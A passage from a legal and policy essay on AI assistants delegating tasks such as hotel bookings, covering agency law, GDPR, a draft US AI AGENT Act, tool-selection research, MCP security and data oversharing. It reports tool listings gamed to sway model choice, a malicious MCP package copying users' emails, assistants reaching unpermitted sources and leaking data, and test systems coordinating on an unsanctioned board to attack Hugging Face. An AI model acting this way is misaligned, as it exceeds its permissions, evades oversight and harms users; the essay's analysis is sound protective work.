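Article 398(3) of the Swiss Code of Obligations covers both paid and unpaid mandates. The representative must perform personally unless the principal has authorised a transfer, circumstances compel one, or custom permits it. These exceptions are close to the English list, but do not include a separate one for mechanical acts.

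Article 1994 of the French Civil Code makes a representative answer for a substitute if the principal gave no power to appoint one, but it does not forbid the appointment. Delegating without permission is thus mainly a risk that the representative takes.

The Draft Common Frame of Reference (2009), a set of model rules by European academics, reverses the usual presumption. A representative may subcontract all or part of the work without asking, unless the contract requires personal performance. The subcontractor must be competent, and the representative remains responsible for the result. A separate rule lets a representative pass on the power to act on the principal's behalf for acts that nobody could reasonably expect the representative to do in person. A draft chapter on agency by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts commercial-law rules, also accepted that a principal may grant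 authority by implication.

The permissive European draft seems the most practical of these rules for routine bookings, since few users care which system enters the reservation. But free subcontracting is fair to the principal only because the representative stays responsible, so it would be unfair for a provider to claim that freedom while disclaiming responsibility in its terms of service.

### Statutes that demand explicit permission

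Some statutes require explicit permission to delegate. A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person, the agent, to handle the affairs of another, the principal. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, the agent may delegate that authority only if the document expressly allows it. The same requirement applies to giving away the principal's property and changing the beneficiaries of the principal's accounts or insurance. An agent with general powers doesn't need a special grant to hire a lawyer, an accountant or another adviser, who helps the agent but doesn't take over the power to decide.

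The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a more flexible rule for companies that process personal data on another organisation's instructions. Under article 28(2), such a processor needs the organisation's written authorisation before it engages a sub-processor, a further company that will handle the same data. The authorisation may be specific, naming the company, or general. If it is general, the processor must tell the organisation about any planned addition or replacement, so that the organisation can object.

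This rule wouldn't normally apply between the hotel user and the provider. The GDPR gives the power of authorisation to a "controller", which decides why and how to process the data, and a consumer booking a holiday is usually just the person whose data it is. General authorisation is still an attractive model for assistants, since a user could approve a list of services once and hear about changes. It works less well when an assistant discovers a new service and uses it a few seconds later, because the user has no time to object.

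### The AI AGENT Act's delegation clause

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (AI AGENT Act, 2026) would be stricter than the GDPR. Under section 3(g)(1)(F) of the June discussion draft, an assistant could not "delegate, assign, or otherwise transfer any authority granted by a user" to an outsider unless the user had given "express, specific, and revocable authorization" and the delegate was subject to the same statutory duties as the assistant, to the same extent.

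The word "express" removes most of the traditional exceptions. A provider couldn't rely on trade custom, an emergency or the nature of the business, so Gilman would have needed the lenders' letter. The word "specific" seems to exclude the general authorisation that the GDPR allows. The draft also prevents providers from contracting out of the duties through terms of service or any form of user consent. A user can therefore permit a particular delegation, but can't agree in advance that the assistant may delegate without permission.

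The condition about equal duties is the more demanding of the two. A summary of the clause by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) mentions only the user's consent. The draft imposes its duties on custodial user agents, and an ordinary booking service is not one, so it must be bound in some other way. The clause itself may bind the service once the user authorises the delegation, or the provider may have to impose the duties by contract before it sends the work, as article 28(4) of the GDPR requires for sub-processors. An assistant that has just found a service through MCP usually has no such contract with it. On the contractual reading, the assistant then couldn't delegate to that service, however clearly the user agreed.

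### Testing the clause on the hotel booking

Assuming the Act covers the assistant in the hotel example, the clause requires consent only when the assistant transfers authority. Requiring it for every tool call would be impractical, because finding a room may take dozens of calls. A tool that adds up three nightly rates gains no power to act for the user, and neither does a search service that receives a city and some dates and returns a list of rooms. The draft separately limits what user data the assistant may share with the search service.

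An ordinary purchase isn't a transfer of authority either, because the hotel is a counterparty. The equal-duties condition supports this, since a hotel that owed the user the same duties as the assistant could hardly bargain over its own price. Giving the hotel payment details doesn't change this as long as it can only use them to charge the agreed amount. A service that could decide how much to charge would have something closer to authority.

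If the booking service that took the $840 sells rooms in its own name, the assistant made a purchase, and the clause does not protect the user even though the money is gone. If the service instead agreed to find and book a room for the user, the assistant gave it authority and needed the user's authorisation to do so. The assistant may not be able to tell which kind of service it is dealing with, so a cautious provider would get authorisation whenever the service will choose the hotel or hold the user's money.

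A user could give enough permission by connecting the service to the assistant once, months before the task. Connecting the service gives express permission, which the user can revoke by disconnecting it. Whether that permission is specific depends on what the user approved. Permission to "book hotel rooms through this service, within the budget I set for each trip" is specific because it identifies both the delegate and the task, while permission to "use my connected apps" identifies neither.

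Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The consent may cover a specified type of transaction that the parties could expect in the ordinary course, so the principal doesn't have to consent to each transaction separately. A court could read "specific" in the draft the same way. That would be sensible for repeated bookings of modest value, provided the screen on which the user agrees makes the scope of the consent clear.

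Revocation is more complicated once the assistant has passed the task on, because under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a revocation takes effect when the other party has notice of it. If the user disconnects a booking service at noon and the service doesn't find out until 12:10, the user may still have to pay for a room it books at 12:05. The U.S. Senate draft would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules for passing revocations on to large platforms, and would have the US standards agency, NIST, identify or develop standards for communicating them in real time. But the delegation clause doesn't expressly require an assistant to tell a delegate that the user has revoked permission.

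### When assistants appoint people or other assistants

Kolt counts delegation among the "evergreen" problems of agency, alongside information asymmetry, authority and loyalty. Kolt's question about human and AI helpers has a plain answer in the older law, where the need for permission is the same for both. If an assistant hires a freelancer through an online marketplace to telephone hotels and choose the room, the user's permission matters just as much as it would if software made the choice. Unlike an AI system, however, a freelancer can personally owe the duties of a sub-agent.

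The draft clause covers a transfer to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", which presumably includes the freelancer. The equal-duties condition would then, oddly, hold the freelancer to duties written for software. The freelancer would have to keep real-time records of their work for the user and get the user's express permission before asking a colleague to make some of the calls.

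That last restriction affects AI systems more. Suppose the assistant uses the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to send the hotel request to a travel company's AI system, and the travel company wants to pass it on to a wholesaler's. At common law, the travel company might have implied permission to do so. Under the draft, it would need the user's authorisation, since it is bound by the same delegation clause as the assistant. But an A2A system doesn't have to disclose how it completes a task, and a user can't specifically authorise a company they have never heard of. The travel company would have to name the wholesaler and wait for an answer, or do the work itself.

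Kolt asks how often an AI system should check with its user. The case law suggests that it should ask for consent when it is about to hand over a decision, or money, that the user trusted it to handle. If it asked on a fixed schedule or before every call to an outside service, it would interrupt the user for tasks as simple as arithmetic, and it might still miss the moment when another company takes over choosing the user's hotel.

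Providers can also split a task among several AI systems that they run themselves. If the words "operated by another entity" qualify everything before them in the clause, these internal handovers need no permission. That is reasonable for a hotel booking. Similarly, a travel agency isn't delegating when one employee passes a file to another. But the number of systems involved can be very large. Davis Wright Tremaine recounts how, in July 2026, systems that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI evaluator METR reported that more than 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. A consumer booking is very different, but a rule about handing authority to other companies doesn't cover what one company's systems hand to each other. For those handovers, the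 user has to rely on the provider's duties to follow instructions and take care.

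## Care in choosing the service

An assistant with permission to use a booking service must still choose the service with care. When de Bussche's lenders accepted that Gilman would need someone in Nagasaki, they urged it to choose with great care, but an agent owes its principal that care even if no one asks for it. Civil lawyers call a breach of this duty *culpa in eligendo*, or fault in choosing. A representative commits it by picking a helper whom a careful person would have turned down. In the hotel example, the provider is at fault if a careful provider would not have let $840 go to that service.

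The French and Swiss codes require different levels of care. Under article 1994 of the French Civil Code, a representative who was free to choose any substitute is liable for one who was notoriously incapable or insolvent. Article 399 of the Swiss Code of Obligations requires due care in choosing and instructing the substitute. A provider that never looked into the booking service might therefore escape liability under the French wording, as long as the service's troubles were not widely known, but under the Swiss wording the failure to look could itself be the fault.

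### The standard for the person choosing

The common law treats choosing a helper as part of an agent's general duty of care. Under section 8.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent owes the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Rhee (2025) argues in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms* that the duty of care is broadest in agency law and narrower in the law of unincorporated firms. A provider that counts as an agent therefore can't expect the latitude the law gives business partners.

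Agents with special skill are held to a higher standard. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the older Restatement (Second) required agents to use the skill that was standard in their locality, plus any greater skill they actually had. Section 8.08 also takes an agent's actual skills into account, and an agent who claims special skill must meet the standard of people who have it. A provider that advertises an expert travel planner would therefore have to choose booking services as skillfully as a competent travel agent does.

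A provider that sells a general assistant and promises nothing about travel has a better argument for a lower standard. But its software can read a company's terms, registration and several hundred reviews in less time than a person needs to find them. Under section 8.08, the skills an agent has count as well as those it claims, so a court could reasonably expect an assistant to do more background reading than a human agent would.

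The most detailed rules on choosing a helper apply to trustees, who manage property for other people. Trustees are a fair comparison for agents because both have the same basic duties of loyalty and care, although the particulars vary with the relationship (Sitkoff 2024). Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most US states have adopted, lets trustees delegate investment work that a prudent trustee with comparable skills could delegate. They must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the helper, setting the terms, and periodically reviewing the helper's work.

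The UK's Trustee Act 2000 likewise applies a duty of care to the selection of agents and requires trustees to keep the arrangement under review. The standard is higher for trustees who have or claim special knowledge, and those acting in the course of a business must also show the knowledge expected in that kind of business. Under both statutes, trustees who choose and review carefully are generally not liable for the agent's mistakes, but that doesn't mean a provider should get the same protection.

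A trustee may interview a fund manager and then employ the firm for ten years, whereas an assistant can pick a service in a second and never use it again. The trustee rules therefore suit a provider's standing list of approved services better than a single pick. The duty to review is especially useful for such a list, because a service may no longer deserve its place a few months after it was added.

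The ordinary-prudence clause in the AI AGENT Act's discussion draft, section 3(g)(1)(D), compares the assistant with a prudent person "in a like position and under similar circumstances". The clause does not mention choosing helpers or set a higher standard for experts, but "like position" would let the regulator compare the assistant with a travel agent instead of a holidaymaker. Another clause forbids the assistant to manage a user's purchases in a way that will cause reasonably foreseeable harm. If a provider knew that a booking service often failed to make bookings, using that service would probably breach both clauses.

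The draft from Senator Mark Warner's office would also let the FTC recognise independent certification bodies to fill in the details. These bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically assess assistants against them. A certified assistant would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier could not earn most of its revenue from any single provider or large platform, but ten providers could each supply a tenth of it, so the industry as a whole could still fund lenient standards.

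### When software picks the helper

No employee of the provider decided to send the $840 to that booking service. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider how US law might treat such a choice. A principal who takes too little care in hiring an agent can be liable for negligent selection if the agent then harms a third party. Gabison and Xian apply that rule to a person's choice of the first AI system. Once that system picks other AI systems for parts of the task, they think the principal is more likely to face a claim of negligent supervision, for failing to monitor or control the system properly.

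Their analysis needs some adjustment for the hotel user because it mainly concerns harm to outsiders and treats the person who delegated the task as a possible defendant. The hotel user is both the principal and the victim, so the user's claim would have to rest on the provider's own duty of care as an agent, or on the contract.

The move from selection to supervision is still helpful. Although a court can't ask whether an employee chose the booking service sensibly, it can ask how the provider set up the selection process, including which services the assistant could reach, what it knew about each one, and what the provider did after earlier complaints. These questions are also easier to answer with evidence, because one setup serves many users and leaves documents, while the reason for a model's single choice may be impossible to recover.

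Gabison and Xian add that supervision should vary with risk. An AI system that designs a public library and orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. Lighter supervision is sensible for one holiday, but a provider may arrange a hundred thousand of them with the same setup, so the small harms from a weak selection process can add up to a great deal.

### How assistants choose tools

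An assistant's model chooses tools largely based on their listings, which the services write themselves, so several research groups have tested which parts of a listing influence the choice.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They showed each pair in both orders because order alone has a large effect. With two unedited copies, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. With one added sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it, the edited copy got more than seven times as much use as the original. A longer description that also claimed active maintenance, a large user base and the trust of a well-known company raised the ratio to about twelve to one. The model could not check any of these claims.

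In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather forecasters, from a real online marketplace and wrote 100 requests for each group. If a group has K services and a model sends a share Pᵢ of its requests to service i, their measure of bias is ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|. It is zero when every service gets an equal share and 0.8 when one of five gets every request. They calculated the same measure for positions in the list and averaged the two. The seven models they tested scored between 0.25 and 0.38, so roughly a quarter to two fifths of the choices would have to move to make the distribution even.

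Most of the models favoured the same services, so several companies' assistants could all send their users to one bad service with an appealing description. The strongest predictor of a choice was how closely the description's wording matched the request, but the features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Training data can also create a preference. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on text full of references to one service, that service's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

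Newer models still respond to small details in a tool's listing. In August and September 2026, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, changing one element of a listing at a time. When two email tools differed only in the label of the recipient field, the tool that used "recipient_id" instead of "to" received between 1% and 10% of the choices. When two order-placing tools differed only in their names, all five models picked the one listed first in at least 92% of trials.

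In the same experiments, when the task was to copy another person into an email and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. Models do follow requirements they can check against the listing. A provider could require a refund policy or a verified operator, for example, but the model could apply the requirement only if someone trustworthy had supplied the information.

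None of these experiments gave the models reliable facts about who ran a tool or how well it had worked before, so they don't show that models would ignore such facts. Li and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and leaving it on might have helped. But o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most easily swayed of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues compared. It used tools with self-promoting descriptions about 17 times as much as competing tools.

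As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues want models to see records of how tools have performed, collected from many assistants and combined by a trusted third party or a shared protocol. Blankenstein and colleagues instead have a small model remove the tools that can't do the job and then pick at random from the rest. Their filter almost never kept an unsuitable tool, but it discarded about 11% of the suitable ones.

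Random choice is fair to the services, but it is a poor way to look after a user. Two services may both be able to book a hotel room while one of them has a long history of unpaid refunds. Performance records deal with that problem directly. A provider could combine the two ideas by filtering for reliability as well as ability, after which a random pick would do little harm. (Payments from services can distort the choice too, but that is a question of loyalty.)

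### The quality of what is on offer

Choosing a service by its description would be less of a problem if nearly all services were sound, and it was less of a problem when most tools only looked things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 public tools, which found that tools that change something in the outside world grew from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

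Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is the largest census of the official MCP registry. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner flagged a serious security flaw in 11.1% of them, but after checking a sample by hand for false alarms, Kraishan put the true figure at about 7.6%. Most of the flawed servers were open to the network without proper authentication. The scanner found no openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

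Servers change often, which is a problem even for an assistant that chooses carefully. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without notice while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's remote address had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the assistant can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a single check before first use can go out of date almost immediately.

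A server's popularity is a weak guide to its security. Kraishan found no overall correlation between a server's stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and its security findings. With code size and age held constant, a server with 1,000 stars had roughly one-fifth the odds of a serious flaw compared with a server with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more flaws, so an assistant that chose the service with the most stars would gain little safety.

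In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common method for controlling access. This matters less for some servers, such as a free weather lookup, which may not need users to sign in. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, though many were probably experiments. An assistant that finds services as it works could still run into servers like these, and the user can't get a refund if the company behind one has disappeared.

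Earlier surveys also found uneven quality. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Of those they scanned, 833 had exploitable flaws and 18 had suspicious tool descriptions. They found that weak ownership checks could let an outsider take over an existing listing. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found many actively maintained projects but also many outdated ones. Kraishan warns against comparing the flaw rates in such studies too closely, because scanners differ in how many false alarms they raise.

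These surveys all measured the quality of software, and the booking service in the hotel example might have had a faultless server. None of them measured whether a company delivers the rooms it sells or refunds customers when it fails to.

### The postmark-mcp package

A tool's description and early behaviour can prove little about whether it is trustworthy, as a package called postmark-mcp showed in September 2025. The package let assistants send email and imitated the email delivery company Postmark. Its developer uploaded it to npm, a public library of JavaScript software, on 15 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). Postmark says the developer built trust over 15 versions, then released another that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. By ThaiCERT's dates, that version came out two days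 after the first upload.

The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the package was getting about 1,500 downloads a week before Koi Security warned about it. OSV's public database of malicious software published its warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version appeared.

Many reasonable checks would have missed the problem. A trial run of an early version would have gone well because the tool did send email, and a search of that database would have found nothing for nine days. But anyone who asked Postmark would have learned that the package was not official, because the company had not published an MCP server on npm. A provider that allowed only the exact version it had reviewed would also have kept the harmful update out, at least until its next review.

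### What registries check

The official MCP Registry does a limited version of the identity check. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. According to Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026), they must also show that they control the software package they list, and the package must come from a trusted public library. An impostor therefore couldn't list a tool under Postmark's domain, but could still use a personal account and a similar name. A careful program would detect the difference, but a model that reads only names and descriptions might miss it.

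The MCP Registry removes illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". It leaves security scanning of the code to others and relies largely on package libraries and other catalogues for closer moderation. One of those libraries is npm, where postmark-mcp appeared.

Other catalogues can set stricter rules, and a provider with its own app directory can inspect each service before admitting it, as phone app stores do. A listing in such a directory is better evidence of quality, but only of the qualities the reviewers examined. For example, a malware review won't reveal that a travel company is about to go bankrupt.

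### Checks a provider could make

An assistant's provider can do most of the vetting once for all its users. It can find out which company runs a service, read that company's accounts and test its refund process before any user needs the service. Unlike a human travel agent, it can also see how thousands of earlier tasks turned out. Each task then mostly requires checking whether anything has changed and whether the service suits that user.

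| What to check | Once, for all users | For each task |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and operator | Identify the company behind the service and confirm with it that the tool is genuine | Confirm that the address and version match the ones the provider reviewed |
| Track record | Compare completed bookings, refunds and complaints across users | Make sure the record covers this kind of booking |
| Permissions | Reject tools that ask for more access than their job needs | Send only the data and payment authority that this booking needs |
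| Security history | Review the code where possible and search public records of flaws | Stop if a new warning has appeared |
| Solvency and complaints | Look at accounts, insurance and refund terms, and try the complaints route | Weigh the amount the user would pay in advance against the service's ability to repay it |

How much checking is reasonable depends on the effort it takes and the harm it prevents. US courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under that test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

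Suppose a provider makes 10,000 hotel bookings a year through a service that fails once in 200 bookings, and a $2,000 investigation would lead it to switch to one that fails once in 1,000. Failures would drop from 50 a year to 10. If each failure costs a user $1,150, the investigation would save users $46,000 a year, and skipping it would be hard to defend.

For a service that the assistant will use only once, the same investigation would save $4.60 on average, so a provider would not be careless to decline to spend $2,000 on it. But the provider can take cheaper precautions, such as having the assistant choose a room that the user pays for on arrival, use a service the provider has already checked, or tell the user that it knows nothing about this one. Skipping an investigation because of its cost doesn't make an unknown service any safer, which is a reason to avoid paying it in advance.

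### Whether a description is enough

A provider might argue that if every assistant chooses services by their descriptions, doing so meets the standard in Section 8.08, which measures care by what agents normally do. People also choose hotels from advertisements, and few would call that reckless.

Common practice is good evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. The court held the owners liable, although tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time. The comparison with human agents also counts against the provider. A travel agent who sent a client's money to an unknown company based on its own brochure would look careless. Unlike a traveller who risks only their own money by trusting an advertisement, the agent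 has agreed to take care of someone else's.

The experiments further weaken the argument. A provider that has read them knows that one flattering sentence, or a place at the top of the list, can determine where its users' money goes.

A description can still be enough when little depends on it. The assistant can pick a calculator by its description and check the answer. It could also use an unfamiliar search service if it confirms the prices elsewhere and sends no personal data. If the provider has already vetted every booking service on its list, the assistant can reasonably use descriptions to decide which one suits the request. But a provider can't reasonably let a service's own description be the only reason for giving it $840.

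Even if the choice of booking service was careless, the hotel user would have to show that it caused the loss. The user has a strong case if a short search would have turned up dozens of unpaid refunds, but a careful provider might also have chosen a service that had served thousands of customers reliably and failed for the first time. The provider would hold much of the evidence. The draft AI AGENT Act requires real-time records, but it does not require them to include the reasons an assistant chose one service over another.

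## Care in instructing the service and checking its work

Even a well-chosen booking service can fail the user if the assistant leaves out the budget, sends more personal data than the job needs, or accepts the results without checking them. An agent's duty of care therefore continues after it chooses a helper. Article 399 of the Swiss Code of Obligations covers choosing and instructing a substitute, but not supervising them afterwards. That is reasonable when the substitute deals directly with the client, who can then supervise them. The hotel user never dealt with the booking service, so only the provider could check its work.

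### Getting the $900 ceiling to the service

An agent still has a duty to follow the principal's limits when it gives the job to someone else. If the user asks for "three nights for at most $900", the assistant must pass that limit on accurately. It can easily get this wrong, because a search tool's maximum-price field could mean the price per night or for the whole stay, with or without tax. An assistant that enters 900 in a per-night field has approved a stay costing up to $2,700.

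*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) suggests a way to catch such errors. The receiving system translates the request into precise permissions in its own terms and returns them for approval. In the paper's example, an accounting system replies to a request for financial data by listing the dataset and columns it takes the request to cover. A booking service could likewise reply "one room, three nights, total charge including tax no more than $900", and the assistant would notice a misreading before any payment.

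In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose that every handover specify the helper's role, the resources it may use and how often it must report. They would also let a system delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome, and have it split up any task whose outcome no one can verify. An assistant could delegate a hotel reservation under this rule because the hotel can confirm it. No one can verify that a hotel is "charming", so if the user wants somewhere charming, the assistant would do better to ask the service for a list and let the user choose.

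A sub-agent that chooses the hotel needs to know the user's price ceiling, but the hotel should not learn it. A seller that knows the user will pay $900 has little reason to offer the room for $840. The assistant can instead ask sellers for prices and discard any that are too high. The assistant therefore has to work out whom a service acts for before deciding what to tell it.

### Confidentiality and necessity

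Section 8.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency bars an agent from using or communicating the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party. An assistant may therefore give a hotel the guest's name, which serves the user, but would plainly breach the duty by selling the user's travel dates to an advertiser. The wording applies less clearly to carelessness, because an assistant that fills an empty field with the user's passport number may not be serving anyone's purpose. The user would then have to rely on the general duty of care.

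Data-protection law applies a stricter test, which is whether the recipient needs the information. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Under Article 28(4), a processor that engages a sub-processor must bind it by contract to the same data-protection obligations the processor accepted, and remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor breaks them.

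Like the rule on authorising sub-processors, this one would seldom protect a holidaymaker, but it could apply to business travel. Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant for booking work trips. The employer is the controller, the assistant's provider is its processor, and a booking service that handles the travellers' data only on the employer's behalf is a sub-processor. If the employer's contract forbids keeping passport details after a trip, the provider must put the same ban in its contract with the booking service. The hotel keeps guest records for its own purposes, so it is also a controller, and article 28(4) does not cover it.

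The AI AGENT Act would give consumers a similar protection. Section 3(g)(1)(A) of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner requires an assistant to reasonably safeguard the privacy and security of user data. Section 3(g)(1)(C) forbids it from collecting, using or sharing that data "except as reasonably necessary to provide the services the user has delegated". The same clause bans using the data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Users can't waive these duties, so a traveller could not trade their booking history for a discount.

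The draft defines user data as information linked, or reasonably linkable, to a specific person. A search for a city and dates falls under that definition when made from a signed-in account, but may not when made anonymously. A provider could therefore reduce its obligations by searching anonymously and adding the guest's name only when it books, as a discreet human agent probably would.

A hotel that only receives the guest's details would not take on the Act's duties, so the user's main protection is that the assistant limits what it sends.

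### How much assistants overshare

In experiments, assistants have shown little restraint in sharing private information. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an early test, gave assistants 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the code-hosting service GitLab. Each task came with chats or emails that mixed useful facts with irrelevant private ones. Depending on the model, the assistants leaked irrelevant private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks, mainly when writing free text. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding an item to a wish list.

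Those models are now old, but newer ones do the same. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The researchers had decided in advance whether the assistant should send each personal detail, ask the user first or withhold it. The unprotected models completed 96% of the tasks, but their rate of releasing details they should have withheld or asked about was roughly 80%. In one example, an assistant reserving a hotel room adds a phone number, passport number and home address from the user's stored profile. Because the booking succeeds, nobody has a reason to check what else the assistant sent.

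Handoffs between teams are a weak point too. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine assistants on 2,150 multi-step cases and recorded what each simulated business system received. Its disclosure rate is the number of private facts the assistant sent to tools that did not need them, divided by the number it could have sent. On the study's invented workflows, the assistants scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but the disclosure rate was 51% for support tickets and 35% for handoffs. Both consist largely of free text, where a model can easily paste in the whole background of a request.

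*ToolMinimize* (2026) found unnecessary personal data in 81–88% of tool calls on 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. The studies' percentages aren't comparable, because some count calls and others count facts or tasks. But all the studies show that completing a task is poor evidence that an assistant withheld unnecessary personal data.

An assistant that works through a browser can also reveal information about its user without typing it. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran assistants 1,080 times on live shopping tasks at Amazon and eBay. The assistants overshared through clicks, scrolling and other navigation about five times as often as through text. In one hypothetical example, a user wants glucose test strips and has emails that mention a divorce. If the assistant clicks a "recently divorced" filter, it tells the shop about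 the divorce.

An assistant's need for data doesn't entitle a hotel to any of it. Providers might reply that assistants need broad access to be useful, and Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that more data and context make an assistant more effective, but that is a reason to let the assistant read the data, not to share it with the hotel. Even the assistant may do better with less, since Roh and colleagues found that removing irrelevant facts from the request beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%.

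### Why a privacy instruction is not enough

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to protect the user's privacy. In Fu and Fu's tests, this cut wrongful releases to 8% or less but also made the models withhold details that the task required. DeepSeek's success on ordinary tasks fell from 98% to 55%. Roh and colleagues found that such instructions sometimes made oversharing worse.

Fu and Fu got better results by inspecting each call after the model had written it. Their program checks where every value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, holds it until the user agrees, or removes it. Wrongful releases fell to 9% on ordinary tasks and 6% on high-risk ones, while 97% of tasks still succeeded. However, that success rate assumes the user approves every request, and a person who has to approve sharing their phone number several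 times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

*GapLeak* (2026) shows that telling an assistant to use only the necessary data limits what it may use but not what it can access. When a fact was missing, assistants searched more sensitive sources that they had no permission to use, and manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had found. A provider that knows this can't reasonably treat one sentence in its standing instructions as sufficient care. It should, for example, block access to the user's medical emails while the assistant is booking a hotel.

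### Credentials with limits

Withholding data achieves little if the assistant gives a service access to the user's whole account. The usual way to avoid this is OAuth, a standard that lets one service use part of an account at another without learning the password. South and colleagues describe a calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller signs in with the airline and approves the request, and the airline gives the calendar a token, a digital pass that covers only the approved access. Each permission in the token is called a scope. "Read itineraries" could be one scope and "change bookings" another. The airline can cancel the token at any time without affecting the password.

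Anthropic released MCP without an authorisation system. Later versions added an optional one based on OAuth, and Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that attackers can intercept and read communications where developers leave such protections out. A more ordinary problem is that a server without authorisation has no standard way to determine whose request it has received or what that person allowed, so the user's limits exist only in the assistant's own instructions. This matters little for a weather forecast but a great deal for a service that can charge a stored card, and a careful provider would refuse to connect to such a service if it had no authorisation system.

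OAuth was designed for simpler handovers. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that a person is present to consent and that access passes only once, from one client to one server. Developers who use it unchanged for assistants tend either to let the assistant reuse the user's token, which makes the assistant appear to be the user, or to give it a broad, permanent key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the user and the assistant, so the service can record who acted for whom.

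South and colleagues build on this idea with three linked credentials. One identifies the user and another describes the assistant. The third, a delegation token, carries the user's digital signature and specifies what the assistant may do and when the permission expires. It can also specify where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. For the hotel request, the token might permit one booking, in one city, on fixed dates, for no more than $900, and expire that night. The booking service would verify all this before acting. South and colleagues prefer this to giving the assistant a card number and a budget in words, because a booking service that stores the card securely can enforce the limit even if the model fails to apply it.

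Such a credential could also protect the user against a claim based on apparent authority, because a hotel that has just read a $900 limit could hardly claim it believed the assistant could agree to $1,400. But this also tells the hotel the user's limit. The assistant can avoid this by choosing the room first and then obtaining a credential for its exact price, $840.

If the booking service brings in a wholesaler, it should pass on less authority than it received. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation. A service with permission to charge up to $900 might allow the wholesaler only to reserve one particular room. Companies still lack a common format for such chains of delegation, and *AI Identity* describes this gap as holding back business adoption. The standards work that the Warner draft assigns to NIST would also cover limited and revocable credentials.

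South and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on outsiders. The company that verifies everyone's identity can see which services a user's assistant visits, and the booking service has to respect the limits it receives. A spending limit also doesn't prove that anyone has delivered anything. In the hotel example, the $840 the service took was well within its spending limit.

### A result is evidence, not an order

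When a booking service replies "confirmed" with a reference number, the reply comes from a company with a financial interest in the booking. A careful assistant treats the reply as evidence and considers how reliable the service is and what depends on the reply being true, which current models often fail to do.

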